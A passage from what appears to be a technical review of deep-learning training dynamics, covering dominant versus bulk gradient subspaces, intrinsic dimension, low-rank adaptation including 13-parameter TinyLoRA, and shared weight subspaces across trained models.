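3. From then on, recompute the dominant subspace at every step and project the batch gradient. One run, called Dom-SGD, keeps only the dominant part. Another, Bulk-SGD, keeps only the remainder.

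Under Dom-SGD, which used only the dominant part of the gradient, the training loss stopped falling and rose slowly over a long run. The weights stayed close to where they had been at the switch. Bulk-SGD, which used only the remainder, reduced the loss as fast as ordinary SGD and moved the weights about as far, even though the projection had removed most of each step.

The networks still had much to learn at the switch. Training accuracy was around 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, compared with 10% and 50% for guessing. Dom-SGD also failed with a different loss function and with two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet8. Most of these results are for training loss, but in one run on the full MNIST set, accuracy on new images followed the same pattern.

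In *DOME*, Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025) got a similar result without computing the Hessian. Their method finds the directions in which the gradients of single examples differ most from the batch average, and removes those directions from every step. Image classifiers trained this way did as well as usual or better, although the filter removed most of the gradient's length.

### The role of minibatch noise

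Song and colleagues then asked why the gradient lies in the dominant subspace. They trained the digit network with SGD for 20,000 steps and then switched to full-batch descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. The share of the gradient in the dominant subspace dropped almost at once from near 1 to near 0. When they switched from full-batch descent to SGD, it jumped back to near 1. Using smaller batches or adding random noise to full-batch descent also raised the share.

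The gradient was always measured on the whole training set, so SGD noise affected it only by displacing the weights. SGD and full-batch descent followed nearly the same path through weight space, but a small displacement from that path was enough to make the gradient lie almost entirely in the dominant subspace. The high energy fractions in the 2018 study therefore mainly reflect this small displacement.

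### A loss with two weights

A loss with only two weights is enough to reproduce the alignment and the failure of dominant-only training:

L(*x*, *y*) = ½(1000*x*² + *y*²)

This is a steeper version of the earlier valley, with its walls along *x* and its floor along *y*. The gradient is (1000*x*, *y*). With a step size of 0.0001, each full-batch step multiplies *x* by 0.9 and *y* by 0.9999. Starting from (1, 1), this gives:

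| Step | *x* | *y* | Loss | Gradient energy along *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 500.5 | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.999 | 61.3 | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.508 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.07% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0% |

The steep weight settles within about 100 steps, when the flat one has barely moved. After that the gradient points along the floor.

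To imitate minibatches, Song and colleagues randomly add either 100*xy* or −100*xy* to the loss at each step. The two losses average to L, but the added term also pushes *x* up or down by 0.01*y* at each step. The pull towards the floor removes only a tenth of *x* per step, so the pushes build up until *x* is typically about 0.01/√(1 − 0.9²), or 0.023, away from zero. The true gradient there is about 23 along *x* and 1 along *y*, so 99.8% of its energy is along *x*, even though all the lasting progress is still along *y*.

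Dom-SGD on this loss moves only *x*. If training switches to Dom-SGD at step 100, *y* stays at 0.99 and the loss hovers around 0.75, of which 0.49 comes from *y* and the rest from the jitter. Ordinary SGD also shrinks *y*, and the jitter shrinks in proportion, so the loss falls to about 0.014 by step 20,000.

The linear argument fails along *x* because it ignores curvature. The first-order gain (step size times squared gradient) is 0.0001 × 526, or about 0.053 per step. But the steps are noisy and the loss curves sharply in this direction, so curvature adds back ½ × 1000 × 0.000105 on average, which is also about 0.053 and cancels the gain. Along *y* the gain is only 0.0001 per step, but almost nothing offsets it, so it accumulates.

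The example doesn't explain as well why Bulk-SGD works. On this loss, Bulk-SGD would freeze *x* at its value at the switch, and an offset of 0.023 would permanently add 0.26 to the loss. The real networks showed no such added loss. Their training loss also changed smoothly when training switched from SGD to full-batch descent, so the jitter probably contributed little to the loss.

The steep weight is still important in this example. Moving *x* by 0.1 from the floor adds 5 to the loss, while moving *y* by 0.1 from 0 adds 0.005.

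### Step-size conditions

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out for quadratic losses in general when a projected step helps. Take a single direction with curvature λ, with the weights at a distance *c* from the floor, and let κ² be the variance of the gradient noise along it. A step of size η then lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2λ*c*² / (λ²*c*² + κ²)

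In the two-weight example, with *y* near 1 and *x* at its typical distance of 0.023 from the floor, the step-size limit for *x* is 0.0001. This equals the step size in use, so the same cancellation occurs and a step along *x* leaves the loss unchanged on average. If *x* is closer to the floor, at 0.01, its limit falls to 0.00002 and a step along *x* makes the loss worse on average. The limit for *y* is about 0.3, thousands of times higher.

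Deng's team proved that when the gap between steep and flat curvature is large enough, there is a range of step sizes at which dominant-only steps raise the loss and bulk-only steps lower it, for nearly any degree of alignment short of total. They also showed that with a constant step size and a distant starting point, alignment first falls and then settles at a high level. The proofs assume that the Hessian never changes and that the dominant directions remain a fixed proportion of all directions as the number of weights grows. A real classifier has about ten dominant directions among many thousands of weights. The theory therefore makes the experimental result unsurprising, but it does not model actual neural networks.

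### Sharpness and stability

Even if the dominant part of the gradient does not reduce the loss, it may affect training in other ways. The main candidate is an effect on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. On the loss ½λ*x*², a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies *x* by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the magnitude of *x* grows without limit.

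In full-batch descent with a large step size, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches this threshold and then hovers there, while the weights swing from one wall of the valley to the other. Researchers call this the edge of stability. When Song and colleagues trained the digit network this way with a step size of 0.1, sharpness settled near 20, as the formula predicts. The gradient then lay mostly in the dominant subspace, even without minibatch noise. Dominant-only training stalled here too, while bulk-only training continued.

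In the same experiments, Dom-SGD lowered the sharpness and Bulk-SGD raised it faster than ordinary training did. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) ran Bulk-SGD from the first step. At a step size of 0.01, a fully connected network reached 37.6–39.6% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, depending on how many directions they removed and how many examples they used to find them, compared with 39.7% for ordinary SGD. At a step size of 0.05, ordinary SGD still reached 39.7%, but the Bulk-SGD results ranged from 18% to 39.6%. Sharpness kept rising, the gradients grew, and some runs diverged.

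They also varied when they made the switch. Dom-SGD made some progress when it started at step 30, but only until about step 50. The two-weight example has a similar early phase, since nearly all of the drop from 500 to 0.5 happens along *x*. "Learning happens in the bulk" therefore describes training after a brief opening phase. Even that phase doesn't seem to need the dominant part, because Bulk-SGD reached its lowest training losses when it started within the first 30 steps. On the two-weight loss, Bulk-SGD would be stuck at 500 if it started that early. Real networks presumably avoid this because their steep directions turn as the weights move.

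Zakarin and Singh gave the dominant and bulk parts of the gradient separate step sizes and tried many combinations. Emphasizing the bulk gave the lowest training loss, but accuracy on new images was highest with relatively more weight on the dominant part. This is only weak evidence that the dominant part helps general performance, because the networks were small and some bulk-heavy settings also did well on new images. If it does help, the effect could be indirect, by steering training towards flatter regions.

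*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) proposes that the dominant subspace helps explain how sharp the loss becomes, but not how the loss falls. It derives the average effect of random movement within this subspace, and adding this effect to full-batch gradient descent made its sharpness develop more like that of SGD. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives that noise along the single steepest direction keeps sharpness below 2/η, and that smaller batches keep it lower still. Experiments on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks matched the predicted dependence on batch size.

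### Other optimizers and distributed training

Momentum, which Adam also uses, replaces each step by a running average of recent ones. Jitter that keeps changing sign largely cancels in such an average, while slow movement in a constant direction adds up. Song and colleagues measured this as an effective step size, meaning how far the optimizer moves along each part of the gradient relative to the size of that part. For the review transformer with full-batch training, the averages over the first 1,000 steps were:

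| Optimizer | Dominant part | Bulk part |
|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

The loss fell faster where the bulk figure was higher. Adam thus does something close to Bulk-SGD. In the digit network, only 5–50% of the length of its updates lay in the dominant subspace. Projecting Adam's updates onto that subspace stopped progress, as it had for SGD.

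In Local SGD, a method for distributed training, several machines train separate copies of a network for a few steps and then average the weights. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, ran it with four machines and five steps between averages. Training stalled when they kept only the dominant part of the averaged step, but closely tracked normal training when they kept only the bulk part. They also found that the copies drift apart mainly along the steep directions, because each copy's noise comes from different batches and both noise and curvature are large in those directions. The differences between copies can therefore be used to estimate the dominant subspace with little compute.

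### A different meaning of "bulk"

Belrose and Scherlis (2024) use "bulk" to mean something else in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, so their finding looks like the opposite result. They report that training confined to their bulk fails, while training in much smaller subspaces works.

Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with a single hidden layer and 4,810 weights to recognise small images of digits. They treated the whole training run as a function from starting weights to final weights and computed its derivative, the training Jacobian. Its singular values measure how much training amplifies or shrinks a small change to the starting weights. Training amplified the change along about 500 directions and shrank it along about 750. Along roughly 3,000 others, which they call the bulk, the singular values were almost exactly 1, so training left the change essentially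 as it was.

When training was confined to a fixed subspace, about 300 of the shrinking directions were enough, as were about 1,000 from the amplifying end. With bulk directions, training failed until the subspace included about 4,000, which is more than the bulk contains.

Moving the weights in this bulk can't lower the loss because they hardly affect the network's output on digit images, though they do affect its output on white noise and on images with inverted colours. The input images mostly determine which directions have little effect. Networks with different random starting weights had similar bulks, as did a network trained on shuffled labels. Training on white noise left almost no bulk.

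Song defines the bulk as everything outside the ten steepest directions. In this network, the bulk would have 4,800 dimensions, and any 300-dimensional subspace would share at least 290 dimensions with it. Bulk-SGD can therefore use almost all the directions that Belrose and Scherlis found sufficient, so the two results are compatible.

Together, these experiments suggest that most learning in small classifiers happens outside the ten steepest directions, but that a few hundred well-chosen directions are enough. No particular few hundred seem to be required, because the network learned in either the shrinking or the amplifying directions, which are perpendicular to each other at the start of training. Training in randomly chosen subspaces can also succeed.

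### How far this applies to language models

The main tests used networks with at most a few million weights and tasks with two or ten classes. In a language model, researchers have to choose the size of the dominant subspace themselves, and finding it takes a lot of computation. In *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), computing the Hessian's top two directions for a transformer with 2 million weights took about 10 seconds each time, and Song's procedure repeats this at every step.

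Zhou's team repeated the dominant-only and bulk-only runs with that transformer on film reviews and got the same outcome. They then scaled the two parts of the step separately, by factors from 0.1 to 3. Scaling the dominant part hardly changed the speed of training, though larger factors caused spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, but tripling both parts made training diverge.

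For larger models, they used the principal components of recent updates to estimate the dominant directions with little compute. They halved the dominant part of each step and multiplied the bulk part by two to four. Language models with 72 million and 134 million weights then needed about half as many steps as with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The smaller model reached a loss of 2.49 on held-out text after 50,000 steps, compared with 2.54 for AdamW after 100,000. This fits the valley picture, in which the steep directions limit the step size and progress comes from moving along the flat ones. But the training still used half of the dominant part, and the team did no run at this scale with the dominant part alone.

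*AMUSE* (2026) comes closer to a bulk-only test. It tracks a Llama-style model with 124 million weights during training with Muon, the optimizer that evens out singular values. The gradient lay largely in the space of the Hessian's top 30 directions, but the share of the update in that space stayed at about 0.01 throughout. A language model can evidently learn while moving very little along those directions.

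This seems compatible with the success of GaLore, one of the low-rank methods from the previous section, which trains well while keeping only the top gradient directions of each matrix. In a model with 120 million weights, *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) finds that the top gradient directions of a weight matrix cover its steepest directions well, especially on the input side. But GaLore allows hundreds of thousands of independent changes per matrix, far more than the 30 in *AMUSE*, so it leaves plenty of room to move along flat directions. The exact choice of directions also seems to matter little. Thomas averaged GaLore's directions over 10,000 steps in a 1-billion-parameter model, and the final perplexity barely changed.

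Nobody seems to have repeated Song's full test, with separate dominant-only and bulk-only runs, on a language model with 100 million or more weights. Based on existing evidence, the bulk-only run would likely succeed. The dominant-only run is harder to predict because it depends on how many directions the researchers count as dominant. It would probably fail with ten or thirty directions, but might do quite well with a few hundred per matrix.

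## Experiments that train only a few parameters

Song's team chose its subspaces by curvature. Other researchers draw weight directions at random before training starts and test how many of them a network needs in order to learn. Sometimes a few hundred are enough for a model with hundreds of millions of weights. A different random draw would have worked about as well, so the result doesn't show that the skill is stored in those few hundred directions.

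### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method. They wrote a network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + M*z*

where θ₀ holds the *p* starting weights, M is a *p*-by-*k* matrix of random numbers, and *z* is a list of *k* trainable numbers, all zero at first. θ₀ and M never change. Adjusting one entry of *z* moves all the weights at once along one column of M, so the network can move only along *k* random directions from its starting point.

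The team trained the network with increasing values of *k* until it reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. That value of *k* is the intrinsic dimension. Requiring 100% gave erratic results because the measured dimension then depended on tiny differences in accuracy.

| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
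| CIFAR-10 photographs, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet photographs, convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

The first network needed only 0.4% as many trainable numbers as it had weights. Li and colleagues also tested 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights mostly added new ways to reach the same performance.

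Intrinsic dimension is not always low, however. On ImageNet, even 500,000 directions, 40% of the number of weights, were not enough. The value also depends on how well the network suits the task. When the team scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, the convolutional network's intrinsic dimension rose from 290 to 1,400, while the fully connected network's stayed at 750. The networks are tiny by current standards, and the study matters today mainly for its method.

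### A few hundred parameters for a language model

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used pretrained weights as θ₀. One of their tasks was MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 sentence pairs for training. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, reached the 90% mark with 322 random directions. A variant that uses some of its parameters to set a separate scale for each layer needed only 207, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 200. On QQP, a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, the value was 774.

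A model can meet the 90% criterion with much less than 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives. In MRPC, about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the threshold is 76.5%, which is about halfway from 67% to 85%.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout the 200,000 steps of pretraining, although the model saw none of these tasks during that time. It was higher for hard tasks than for easy ones at every stage. Among published models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, though their training also differed.

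The team interpreted intrinsic dimension as a measure of how much a task adds to what the model has already learned. The models they studied are now several generations old, but this interpretation has held up better than the idea that each task has its own small set of weight directions.

### Why random directions are enough

Suppose that solving a task means satisfying *m* linear conditions on the weights, Cθ = *b*, where C has one row per condition. Substituting the formula for θ gives

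(CM)*z* = *b* − Cθ₀

This is a system of *m* equations in *k* unknowns. Because M is random, the equations are independent with probability 1 whenever *k* is at least *m*, so they have a solution. If *k* is smaller than *m*, the probability of a solution is zero. With 200 conditions, almost every random subspace of 200 or more dimensions therefore contains a solution, whether the model has 1,000 weights or 355 million.

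Li and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group had to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Training could meet all ten conditions by adjusting the numbers along ten random directions, but not along fewer. The solutions form a flat surface with 990 dimensions.

In this picture, an intrinsic dimension of 200 is the number of conditions a good solution must meet. The 200 directions used in the experiment are not special. The result shows that good solutions are plentiful, but it gives no reason to think that a particular set of 200 directions contains the skill.

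Some directions may still matter more than others. Each row of C is a weight direction, and moving along it is the most efficient way to change the condition that row represents. A random direction has a small component along every row, and training combines many of these components to produce the required change. The task may depend on 200 specific combinations of weights, but an experiment with random directions can't identify them or show whether other skills depend on them too.

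The equations also explain why training failed in what Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk, the directions that barely affect the output, even though training in a random subspace works. C times a bulk direction is close to zero, so even thousands of bulk directions cannot satisfy the conditions. A random direction almost always has some component outside the bulk.

When training relies on small components, the weights have to move further. In the toy problem with 20 random directions, the nearest solution inside the subspace is typically about ten times as far from the start as the nearest solution overall. In real networks, the conditions for a solution are not linear, and the solution surface can curve away over long distances. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) therefore relates the number of directions needed to how large the low-loss region looks from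 the starting weights. This apparent size depends on both the region's actual size and its distance, so pretraining could lower the intrinsic dimension by making the region larger or by bringing the starting weights closer to it.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proved that the counting argument is exact for flat solution sets but can fail for others. In three dimensions, an infinite plane and the surface of a ball are both two-dimensional. A random line meets the plane with probability 1, but a random line or plane can miss the ball. Under the paper's strict definition, which requires an intersection with probability 1, any bounded solution set has an intrinsic dimension equal to the total number of weights. The 90% criterion reduces this problem because it also accepts weights close to an exact solution.

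They also worked out a case with a real network structure, in which a "student" with one hidden layer of *M* neurons has to reproduce a smaller "teacher" with *R* neurons from unlimited data with *n* inputs. The intrinsic dimension lies between *R*(*n* − 2) + *M* and *R*(*n* + 1) + *M*. For 100 inputs, 5 teacher neurons and 1,000 student neurons, it is between 1,490 and 1,505, while the student has 102,000 weights. Doubling the student's size would add another 102,000 weights but only 1,000 to the intrinsic dimension. This is consistent with the finding that bigger networks mainly have more redundant solutions.

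In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested more directly whether good solutions lie close to pretrained weights. They added a little random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and measured what share of the noisy copies beat the original on a task. This share rose steadily with model size. They also generated many noisy copies, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting. This matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most settings, although some of the comparisons gave voting an advantage because the trained models answered only once.

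The noise that improved a copy most on one task tended to make it worse at others, and this specialisation increased with model size. If one dominant direction improved skill in general, copies that happened to move along it should have done better on most tasks. Gan and Isola found little sign of this, though they attribute part of the gains to better formatting of answers.

### Low-rank adaptation

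In the random-subspace method, the directions stay fixed. LoRA learns its directions during training. The change it adds to a weight matrix W is a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Developers also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. The rows of A are input patterns, and the columns of B are output patterns.

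These 65,536 numbers have 64 redundant dimensions, because transforming B by an invertible 8-by-8 matrix and A by its inverse leaves their product unchanged. *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (Takeda, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact. More importantly, unlike the random-subspace method, LoRA can reach any matrix of rank 8, and together these matrices span all 16.8 million dimensions. LoRA's success shows that a task needs only a low-rank change, as long as training can choose which one.

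Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA in 2021, examined whether different runs learn the same directions. They trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 on GPT-3 and compared the subspaces of the two A matrices. Their top directions overlapped by more than 0.5, while most of the remaining directions did not match. Since the matrices are 12,288 wide, a random direction would overlap with the full 64-dimensional subspace by only about 0.005 (64/12,288). Two rank-64 adapters with different random starting values also shared some of their top directions. Hu and colleagues concluded that the useful change has very low rank and that the other directions may be mostly noise.

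The agreement between runs is well above chance, but the shared direction may not encode a skill. Gradients are built from input activations, so two runs on the same data could learn the same top direction just because the inputs have a large component in common.

### When low rank runs out of capacity

Takeda and colleagues wrote in 2026 that LoRA often performs worse than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes conditions under which the gap disappears. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately in each case. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at equal rates would be misleading.

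In supervised training on instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the earlier this happened. They kept learning after that point, but more slowly. Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to the dataset containing more information than the adapter can store.

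LoRA's performance depends on more than capacity. With large batches, it did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank. The choice of matrices also mattered. Adapters on only the attention matrices (rank 256, 250 million parameters) did worse than adapters on the MLP layers, the other main group of matrices (rank 128, 240 million parameters).

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this from a rough estimate of how much information the training provides. A model trained on written solutions can learn from every token, but a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits.

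Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions, even when they score equally well. This is another sign that many different weight changes can produce the same performance on a task.

### Training 13 parameters

Three million is still a large number of parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced it with a method they call TinyLoRA:

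1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix and keep its top two directions on the input and output sides.
2. Connect them with a 2-by-2 mixing matrix, R, so that the change to the weights is UΣRVᵀ. Here U and V hold the top directions and Σ their singular values.
3. Write R as a sum of fixed random matrices, each multiplied by one trainable number.
4. Use the same trainable numbers for many weight matrices, or for all of them.

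With full sharing, the method can change every adapted matrix in a model by adjusting a single number. Morris and colleagues trained with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, and rewarded exact answers. In their main result, training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%.

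A second set of runs used harder problems for training and six mathematics benchmarks for testing:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six | Share of full training's gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |

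The two GSM8K baselines differ by 12 points for the same untrained model. The 88.2% comes from an earlier study by another team, so the difference presumably reflects the prompt, the answer format or the scoring. If such details can shift a score by 12 points, a similar gain from training may also come largely from format. Another weakness of the average is that nearly two thirds of its rise with 13 parameters comes from two competition tests with only 30 and 40 problems.

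In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly simplified TinyLoRA on ten models. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised the MATH500 score by 6.9 points with four trained parameters and by 16.9 with 256. An ordinary LoRA with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, training four or fewer parameters added at most 1.9 points.

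Poor optimization probably does not explain those weak results. With so few parameters, Kulkarni's team could also use Bayesian optimization, which proposes values, scores the resulting model on a batch of problems and uses the scores to choose the next values. This added 10.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B with four parameters, compared with 6.9 for GRPO, but it did no better than GRPO on the other three models. For those three, adjusting the model along so few directions seems to allow little improvement.

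The study also gives reason to doubt the size of Morris's gains. In it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 2.9 points from an ordinary LoRA, whereas Morris and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points on MATH500 from full training. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Kulkarni's team limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Still, training only a dozen parameters seems to work for certain models and test conditions rather than for language models in general.

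TinyLoRA's directions are only partly random, because they combine the top two singular directions of each weight matrix. Morris and colleagues did not compare these with random or minor singular directions. Using more than two singular directions made the results worse, and they suspect this is because the trainable numbers become harder to optimize. The experiment therefore shows that training a dozen numbers can be enough, but not whether success depends on using the dominant directions of the weight matrices.

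### Existing skills and new knowledge

The thirteen trained parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 208 bits, enough to store about 62 random decimal digits. That is far too little for the answers to thousands of training problems, let alone a general method for solving them. Nearly everything the trained model uses must therefore come from its pretrained weights. Those weights stay frozen, so the experiment gives no information about how the skill is arranged within them.

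Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Consistent with this, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to their best performance, as one would expect if they had more knowledge to draw on. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, and Qwen's developers report that pretraining included data meant to improve mathematics. Thinking Machines used a Llama model for its main reinforcement-learning tests because of Qwen's pretraining data.

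The training method matters too. With supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues propose that training on written solutions makes the model learn irrelevant details along with useful ones, while a reward indicates what matters. However, the written solutions also came from outside the model, while the model generated the reinforcement-learning attempts itself, and the study did not separate the effects of these two differences.

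Li and colleagues also trained a network on random labels, which it can only memorise, so the results show more clearly what storing new information requires. With ten classes and 50,000 images, the labels contain about 166,000 bits. For real labels, 750 numbers were enough. At 32 bits each, they hold 24,000 bits, so that network can't have memorised its training set. For random labels, the network needed 190,000 numbers, about 250 times as many. Those numbers can hold more than 6 million bits, 37 times what the labels contain, so intrinsic dimension is at best a loose guide to how much a network has stored.

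Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, looked for a similar contrast in language models by training rank-8 LoRA adapters for 18 models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. They split what each adapter adds to a layer's output into its average over all inputs and a remainder that depends on the input. Keeping only the average preserved 85% of the adapters' gain. They then trained a simpler adapter that adds one vector per layer, the same for every input. Its mean accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this adapter trains about 40,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

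A constant vector is the same for every question, so the frozen model has to do all the computation that depends on the input. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the capacity and training only had to elicit it. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the change in the model's activations for a single input had a cosine of 0.91 with the average change, but a LoRA with random weights already gave 0.84. Most of this agreement therefore comes from what the inputs have in common, not from training. The average change is sufficient for most of the gain but not always necessary, since removing it still preserved between 61% and 84% of the gain, depending on the method.

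They also trained adapters on a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, which the models could only have learned from the new data. On these tasks, the average part of the LoRA adapter preserved 74% of the gain, compared with 92% for simple operations such as repeating the last word of the input. But constant vectors trained directly on the cipher or the table did as well as LoRA, so adapters of this size can evidently store new information as well as bring out existing skills.

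The number of bits therefore matters more than the number of directions. At 16 bits each, 40,000 numbers hold 640,000 bits, which is more than enough for a table. A gain from training 13 numbers has to come almost entirely from what the model already contained, but a gain from an ordinary LoRA with millions of parameters could also come from the training data. To find out which, researchers have to test the adapted model on material that the training data could not have taught it.

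## Comparisons of many trained models

Training a handful of parameters shows how few one task needs, but not whether different tasks use the same weight directions. To find out, researchers compare the weights of many trained models. The main study is by Kaushik and colleagues, who have revised it since December 2025. They call the directions that models of one architecture share in a layer a "universal subspace".

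### How the comparison works

The method is a version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each layer, the team:

1. takes the weight matrix from every model and stacks the rows;
2. subtracts the average row;
3. computes the singular value decomposition of the stack and keeps the top directions;
4. rebuilds each model by projecting its rows onto these directions and adding the average row back.

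One collection consisted of 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task. The adapters have rank 16, so each A matrix has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers, and stacking all 500 A matrices for one layer gives 8,000 rows. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variance.

Describing an adapter takes more than 16 numbers, because the method compresses only one side of each matrix. Each of the 16 rows in an A matrix still needs 16 coefficients, so the matrix needs 256 instead of 65,536. A full 768-by-768 matrix from a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) would need 12,288 coefficients instead of 589,824. A second version of the method compresses both sides and needs 256 for that matrix. The tested adapters probably used more than 16 directions. By this count, 16 would make the stack of A matrices about 170 times smaller,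 but the team reports that the collection became 19 times smaller.

*Compress then Serve*, the source of the 500 adapters, had already compressed such collections jointly. *Compress then Serve* (2024) approximates the weight change of adapter *i* as

B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ* ≈ UΣ*ᵢ*V

where all adapters share U and V, and only the small matrix Σ*ᵢ* is specific to one adapter. A server can then keep U and V in memory and swap only Σ*ᵢ*. This method works on the product BA, which determines what the adapter does. Kaushik's team decomposes A and B separately. Since these are not unique, the team describes its result as a pattern in the stored matrices rather than in the weight change itself.

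### How well the rebuilt models perform

| Collection | Original score | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral adapters, unseen tasks (word overlap with reference answers) | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Vision transformers in the collection (accuracy) | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Vision transformers outside the collection (accuracy) | 91.3 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50s trained from scratch, each left out of the analysis in turn (accuracy) | 81.00 | 77.91 |

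The roughly 500 vision transformers came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The team kept 16 directions per layer and left the first and last layers unchanged. On the five unseen models, the 3.5-point drop in accuracy means about 40% more errors.

For the adapters, the score depended heavily on how many were in the collection. On nine unseen tasks, it was 55.8 when the shared directions came from 50 adapters, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. The comparison includes no score for Mistral without an adapter, so it's hard to tell how much of each adapter's benefit remained.

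As a control, the researchers rebuilt the adapters from the next directions after the ones they had kept, and performance was far worse. This shows that the choice of directions matters, but the control is weak because the later directions capture less of each adapter by construction. A stronger control would compare sets of directions that account for the same amount of variance.

Kaushik and colleagues also froze the shared directions and trained only the coefficients on new image tasks. This means training about 10,000 numbers, compared with 86 million for full training. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points on four of the five datasets, but on Flowers, a set of flower photographs, it fell from 98.82% to 90.1%, so there were about eight times as many errors. The shared directions came from only four or five models, so a larger collection might do better. But the experiment lacks a comparison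 with random directions, and a few hundred of those were enough in Aghajanyan's experiments, so success with 10,000 coefficients is not strong evidence that the shared directions are special.

### The common starting point

Principal components describe how models differ. If three models have the weights (5, 1), (5, 2) and (5, 3), all the variance lies along the second weight once we subtract the mean. If the first weight supports a skill that all three models have, the analysis will miss that weight, because subtracting the mean removes it.

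With real matrices, the role of the mean depends on the version of the method. The two-sided version averages each weight over all models. If the models are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, this average is close to the pretrained weights, and adding it back restores nearly everything the copies have in common. The shared directions then only need to describe how the copies differ.

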